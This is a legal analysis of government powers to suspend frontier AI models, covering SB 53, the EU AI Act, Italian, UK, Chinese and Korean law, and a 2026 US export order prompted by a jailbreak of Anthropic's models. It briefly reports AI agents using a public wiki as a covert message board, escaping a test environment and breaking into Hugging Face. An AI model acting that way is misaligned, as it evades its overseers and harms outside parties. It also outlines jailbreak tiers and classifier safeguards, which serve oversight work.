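Suppose tests show that Heron can help an amateur make a pathogen, and the developer keeps it online. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue if the company lied about the risk, failed to publish or report something the law requires, or broke its own framework. Keeping Heron online therefore violates SB 53 only if the company promised in its framework to suspend the model in this situation. The company could then owe up to $1 million, which is less than even the smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in each day. SB 53 has no provision making each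 day of operation a separate violation.

New York's final act lets its Attorney General sue on the same grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois penalties mirror New York's and that private citizens have no right to sue.

California's Attorney General might still get an injunction by another route. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and the state's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a developer to break its framework, so a judge might order the developer to follow it. The developer would reply that SB 53 provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers but mentions only fines for breaking a framework, which suggests that legislators did not want injunctions for that violation. New York's act also preserves other remedies, and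 the state's Attorney General has long had the power to seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

Even a successful lawsuit of this kind would only hold the developer to its own framework. A company that promises to shut down a dangerous model therefore takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care would have limited the advantage of a vague framework, but SB 53 has no such duty. SB 53 also lets a developer remove a shutdown promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

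## Powers to withdraw or suspend a model outside the United States, 2023 to 2026

American state laws let attorneys general sue a developer that breaks its published promises, but they don't let any official take a model offline. Some other governments have that power. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT out of the country in 2023, and the European Commission has been able to order a model withdrawn since August 2026. China can suspend AI services that break its rules, and South Korea can order a company to stop violating its AI law. The United Kingdom has no express power over AI models, although a broad emergency statute might cover them.

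### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 the president of Garante Privacy, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect required OpenAI to block users in Italy. Il Foglio (2023) called the decision the first of its kind.

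The Garante's concern was privacy, not dangerous capabilities. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. A later decision in the same case (Garante Privacy, 2024) also listed inaccurate information in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI offered the service only to people over 13.

The president could act alone because the matter was urgent, but the authority's four-member board had to confirm his order within a month or it would lapse. The board confirmed it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and kept running its models for everyone else.

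On 11 April the board set conditions for suspending the order. OpenAI had to explain how it processed data, choose a proper legal basis for training, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data and correct or delete false information about themselves. According to Garante Privacy's press statement *ChatGPT*, the company had until 30 April to comply. It had until the end of September to introduce a more reliable age check. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it.

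In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot about their data and training, and gave them 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy, 2025). They replied two days later that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted their processing of Italian users' data the same day (Garante Privacy, 2025). *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* (Romano) identifies the legal basis as the same article of the GDPR. Unlike the order against OpenAI, this one was definitive (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*), so it will not lapse by itself.

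DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, and the order covered only the companies' own data processing. Anyone in Italy who had downloaded the weights could therefore keep running the model on their own computer without sending DeepSeek any data.

The Garante acted quickly because it did not need a judge's permission or proof of physical danger. But this power would be of limited help in the Friday-night case. If someone used Heron to attack Italian cities' water systems, the Garante would still need to find a breach of privacy law. Its order would also cut off only Heron's users in Italy, and the attacker might be anywhere.

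### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" has extra duties to assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

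Article 93 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A provider that refuses the request can face a fine.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products, but not for models. By analogy, withdrawing Heron would mean no longer supplying it in the EU, and recalling it would also mean disabling it for existing customers. As under SB 1047, the developer could withdraw or recall only the copies it controlled, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over people who have downloaded the weights.

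The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91. The request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert.

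Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access that the Commission can demand for an evaluation may include the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

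Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Most serious cases would probably end this way, since the company would keep its product on the market and the Commission would avoid a lawsuit.

Article 93 does not require any of these stages before a withdrawal. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission impose withdrawal, the harsher measure, with less preparation than it needs to require mitigation. A court would probably not accept this unless the danger was obvious, because EU institutions must act proportionately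 and normally have to hear a company before deciding against it.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

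### How long a withdrawal would take

The law sets very few deadlines for the Commission, so its record is the best guide to how quickly it acts. It sent its first requests for information in late August 2026 and was still analyzing the replies in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The Commission has been slow to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It has opened more than a dozen cases since 2023, some of which have run for years, but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. It fined one of them, the social network X, about two years after opening the case. The AI Office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned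 staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

These are rough estimates for a case in which the provider disputes the danger but answers the Commission's requests:

| Stage | Estimated time | Is it compulsory before a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, and analysis of the reply | 2 to 4 months | No, but likely |
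| Evaluation of the model | 2 to 6 months | No, but likely |
| Structured dialogue | 1 to 3 months | No |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 1 month | – |
| Fine if the provider refuses | A further 1 to 2 years | – |

On these figures, a withdrawal would take between five months and a little over a year. If the provider refused, it might keep the model on the market for another year or two before it had to pay anything.

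### The Commission's emergency measures

The Commission has a much faster option under the implementing regulation, rather than the AI Act itself. Article 5(3) of that regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to the provider having infringed the Act. The power took effect with the regulation on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

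Article 5(3) does not require an evaluation or dialogue first and sets no minimum time for the provider to reply. It also sets no end date for the measures, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days.

A provider could challenge the Commission's power to impose an emergency ban by arguing that the AI Act only authorizes "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that can end in a fine, and that a ban is neither. EU legislators put the Commission's interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission also might not be able to fine a provider for ignoring an interim order, because Article 101 mentions measures under Article 93 but not measures under the implementing regulation. It might have to fine the underlying infringement instead.

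In a European version of the Friday-night case, the Commission could argue that Heron's developer had failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risk. It could then order Heron off the EU market that weekend, if it could adopt a decision in time. The developer would have to obey unless a court suspended the order. But the developer could comply by blocking its European customers and leaving its servers in Ohio running, so an attacker in Brazil could keep using Heron against Italian water systems.

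### Stop buttons and national authorities

The AI Act also requires a stop function, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can safely halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

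If a water company used a high-risk system built on Heron to control its pumps, its engineer would need a way to stop the system without causing a flood. Pressing the stop button would leave Heron running for everyone else, and the Act does not give any official the right to press it. The requirement is therefore much narrower than SB 1047's full shutdown.

Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country. If another member state objects, the Commission decides the matter.

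This power can reach some copies of a model that Article 93 cannot. If an Italian bank downloaded Heron, fine-tuned it and used it to decide on loans, an Italian authority could order the bank to stop, even though Heron's developer had no control over that copy. National authorities have a smaller role in overseeing products such as ChatGPT. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

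### What the code of practice requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that helps providers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a signatory must decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce it before going further. The code's measures include keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it, "as necessary".

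The code therefore covers models already on sale and models a company uses internally, neither of which the Seoul commitments expressly mention. If Heron's developer had signed the code and then found that Heron could help an amateur make a pathogen, it would have to add effective safeguards or take Heron off the market, without waiting for the Commission to act.

As under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can ask how the company applied them and can test the model. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

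### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

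On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The company had reported the incident to the Commission, but Regnier would not say when. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks.

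In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests for information (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. ECO reported that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that Virkkunen thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, the Commission could hardly order a withdrawal in time to prevent much harm.

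Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the October requests an investigation, which seems premature because Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step in November. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found any breach. By early December, the Commission had not announced a withdrawal, recall, interim order or fine under these powers.

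Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so some lawyers think it does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

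The official's interpretation has some appeal, since a model that breaks into a real company is no longer confined to a test. But even if a court agreed, the power of withdrawal would be of little use against an unreleased model, because a company can't withdraw something it has never put on the market. The Commission would have to demand mitigation measures instead, and it would need an evaluation before it could do that.

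### The United Kingdom's emergency law and proposed shutdown power

No British law expressly lets a minister shut down an AI model. The most likely substitute is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations. Emergencies include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for example by killing people or disrupting supplies of water or energy. The event must be happening, have happened or be about to happen. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be too weak or too slow to deal with the emergency.

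Emergency regulations can prohibit activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so the government could probably use them to stop a model in a British data center. If the model ran abroad, the government might have to order British network operators to block it. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations lapse seven days after the government presents them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. The government did not use this power even during the coronavirus pandemic, when it relied on public-health law and a new statute.

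The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centers under the UK's cybersecurity rules, according to a minister in a parliamentary debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The campaign group ControlAI published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security.

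In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Both amendments are only proposals. Even if Sobel's became law, the government would have to make the regulations before a minister could shut anything down.

A power over data centers could stop a stranger from running a downloaded copy of Heron on rented British servers, which an order to Heron's developer could not do. But closing a whole data center might also take down hospital records or a payroll system, so a minister would usually prefer to stop only the AI system. The proposed power would not help with models hosted abroad. Britain also cannot keep such models available. In June 2026, a US order cut off foreigners, including those in Britain, from two Anthropic models.

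Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as the Garante can. In October 2023 it threatened Snap with such an order over the company's chatbot, My AI. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap carried out a better risk assessment, so the chatbot stayed online.

### China's power to suspend AI services

China regulates generative AI mainly as an online service. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off anyone who uses the service to break the law.

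If a provider breaks these rules and no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or if the violation is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, can ask other agencies to block a service based abroad that breaks them.

Chinese officials can use this power only if the rules have been violated, so finding that a model is dangerous is not enough by itself. This may not restrain them much, because the rules include broad duties to uphold "core socialist values" and not to endanger national security. More importantly, the measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese Heron 2 that was still in training.

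China's Cybersecurity Law separately allows officials, with approval from the State Council (the country's cabinet), to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident. This could cut a data center off from its users, but the servers could keep running, and the law does not mention AI models.

Most of China's known enforcement has been against small products. The Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025 and reported two months later that it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents. There is no well-documented case of China ordering a leading developer to shut down a frontier model because of a catastrophic risk.

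### South Korea's orders to stop a violation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system that took at least 10^26 operations to train, and must be ready to monitor and respond to accidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate suspected violations and order companies to stop or correct them.

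This is not an express power to shut down a dangerous model. If Heron's developer had never assessed the model's risks, the ministry could order an assessment and might argue that the developer had to suspend Heron until it was done. If the developer had done everything the law requires and Heron still turned out to be dangerous, the ministry would have no violation to stop.

The maximum fine for disobeying the ministry is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would not deter a frontier developer. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so there has been little chance to see whether these orders work.

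In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator. People who had already installed the app could keep using it. DeepSeek resumed downloads in late April, after changing its privacy policy.

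## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. No American statute expressly lets an official take an AI model offline, but the order had much the same effect. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

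### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", a label for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified benchmarking process. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

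Trump had shelved an earlier draft in May. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, though some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Before the draft appeared, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before they can be sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the signed order rejected that approach. Trump wrote in the signed order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a mandatory licensing or permit requirement.

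This disclaimer applies only to the section that sets up the framework, and another clause preserves agencies' authority under existing laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Lutnick therefore did not violate the order by requiring a license under a different law, although he made the promise of a voluntary system much harder to believe.

### From the release to the shutdown

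Anthropic had first shared Mythos in April with a small group of companies, in a program called Project Glasswing, because it thought the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. On 9 June it released two versions of one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber tasks.

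No law required anyone to approve the release, and it is unclear whether the government approved it or only did not object. Freifeld reported that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source who said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

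Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

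Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic left them running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives 5:21 pm as the time the company received Lutnick's letter. Users lost access by about 10 pm.

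Some accounts, including The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, start the 90 minutes at the letter instead of the 1 pm call. The call is the more plausible start, because the license requirement took effect immediately and a grace period after the letter would have made little sense. Anthropic missed the deadline whether it expired at 2:30 pm or 6:51 pm.

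### Whom the order barred

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. The export rules do not treat US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order barred access for a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa but not for her American colleague. Read literally, the order also stopped Anthropic from sending either model to an American in Paris, because Paris is a foreign destination.

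Anthropic could not apply that distinction on a Friday evening. Billing and internet addresses suggest where users are, but two people in the same office can have different nationalities. Many customers also reach a model through software that sends it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that an American company could break the rules if its foreign staff used such software, even if they never logged in to Anthropic's service.

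The order did not require Anthropic to stop inference, halt training or delete any weights. Anthropic's American employees could have kept using both models internally, while their foreign colleagues could not. The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online for everyone.

The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted from a lack of records on users' nationality, and it might not happen again. Mondaq (2026) reported that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic had reliable data on this, it could obey an identical order and keep serving Americans.

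### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that his legal reason was an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining or using the models, according to Freifeld. Administration officials, however, talked to reporters mostly about the jailbreak. One official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

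These reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could sign up for Fable 5 and use the jailbreak. But an American criminal could also use it, and nothing in the order prevented that.

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The model had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

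Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked what an ordinary defender would ask. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban, arguing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

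Anthropic's defense also depends on how its safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each conversation and block suspicious requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a wide margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin, a narrow harmful one produces a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one produces a range of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's discovery as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

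The results from weaker models are good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers very little. A cautious official would want to know what the same technique might have extracted from Fable 5 with a harder target, and the results are weaker evidence about that. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but outsiders could not verify much of this. The government told them even less. An article for the Atlantic Council noted that it never publicly disclosed a specific threat.

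Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see which technical finding supported the order.

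### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, while Fable 5 stayed barred, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 companies and institutions. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's non-citizen staff could use the model, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

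Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could vet a hundred organizations, but not the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to Fable 5. The exemption for foreign employees shows that Commerce could have written a narrower order on 12 June.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

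Lutnick relied on three commitments from Anthropic, which DW reported from a letter seen by Reuters. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on release protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contained no criteria for deciding when either had happened, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a review of the summer by the law firm Spencer Fane.

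Anthropic also announced that it will give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These arrangements resemble the voluntary review in the June executive order, except that Anthropic negotiated them while its best models were offline. Commerce's terms also kept Mythos 5 limited to approved US organizations, according to the Atlantic Council, so some of the restriction continued by agreement after the order ended.

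### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers the act through regulations, usually by putting items on a public control list that exporters check to see whether they need a license for a particular country. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added the weights of advanced models to that list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. As a result, no entry on the list plainly covered Fable 5.

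BIS can avoid the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. An order covering every foreigner in the world was new. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

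An export order could apply inside California through the rule on deemed exports. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Engineering firms have long had to consider this rule when they hire foreign staff.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user. This regulation covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Commerce used it to bar all foreigners, without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

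The government can answer that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct use. A customer in Canada could pass the model's answers to Russian intelligence, and a company that doesn't know who its users are can't prevent that. This worry is reasonable for a dangerous product, but the same argument would support a worldwide ban on almost any online service that foreign spies might find useful.

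The other provision lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they believed the law required. If Commerce skipped a required step, this provision gives the order little support. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the members also asked about the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and whether other models had the same capability. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the House's shutdown bills the following month.

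### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5's weights never left the servers that ran it. A user in Toronto, for example, sent a question over the internet and received an answer. The order's legality depends largely on whether such an exchange exports anything.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things Commerce might be trying to control. He called the department's legal authority plausible but thought it depended on how far the order went.

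| What Commerce controls | Who loses access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can obtain them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Well |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who would receive, for example, attack code | Arguably |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Poorly, unless Commerce can show that use amounts to a transfer of technology |

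The government's case starts from the fact that an export need not be physical. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, wrote in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which might include some of a model's answers. If Heron wrote working attack code for somebody in Brazil, its developer would have sent that information to Brazil, just as if an employee had emailed it.

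This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. A soup recipe from Heron is not controlled technology, and most answers are more like the recipe than the attack code. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters could not reliably separate controlled answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about this, and Anthropic's eventual solution was a better filter.

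Commerce could also cite distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a competitor can copy much of what makes a model valuable by collecting enough answers, access to the model resembles a gradual transfer of its underlying technology.

The opposing case relies on how BIS has interpreted its own rules. Inside the United States, only a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person counts as a deemed export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS said in 2016 that a release must reveal the underlying technology and that potential access is not enough. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5's users never saw its weights, architecture or source code.

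The essay's best reply to the distillation argument is an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to explain why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot conversation one.

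The House also seems to have doubted that export controls covered remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not clearly reach them. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

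Anthropic might also have used an exception for published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this plausible because Fable 5 was widely available. But Anthropic would have trouble claiming that it had already distributed the software to the public while also arguing, on the question of releases, that its users never received it.

Opponents have the better argument about ordinary use of a hosted model, and the government has the better one about weights. Either way, a company that received the letter would have to obey or risk prosecution long before a judge ruled.

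### What a court could review

Congress made export decisions unusually hard to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can normally set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or poorly explained, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from that review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its authority.

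The argument that Commerce lacked authority is difficult to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over forced labor. The company argued that the statute did not allow controls for that reason, and the court required it to show a clear violation of the law. Under this standard, a judge might think Commerce misread the word "export" and still uphold the order, because the statute does not plainly forbid the department's reading.

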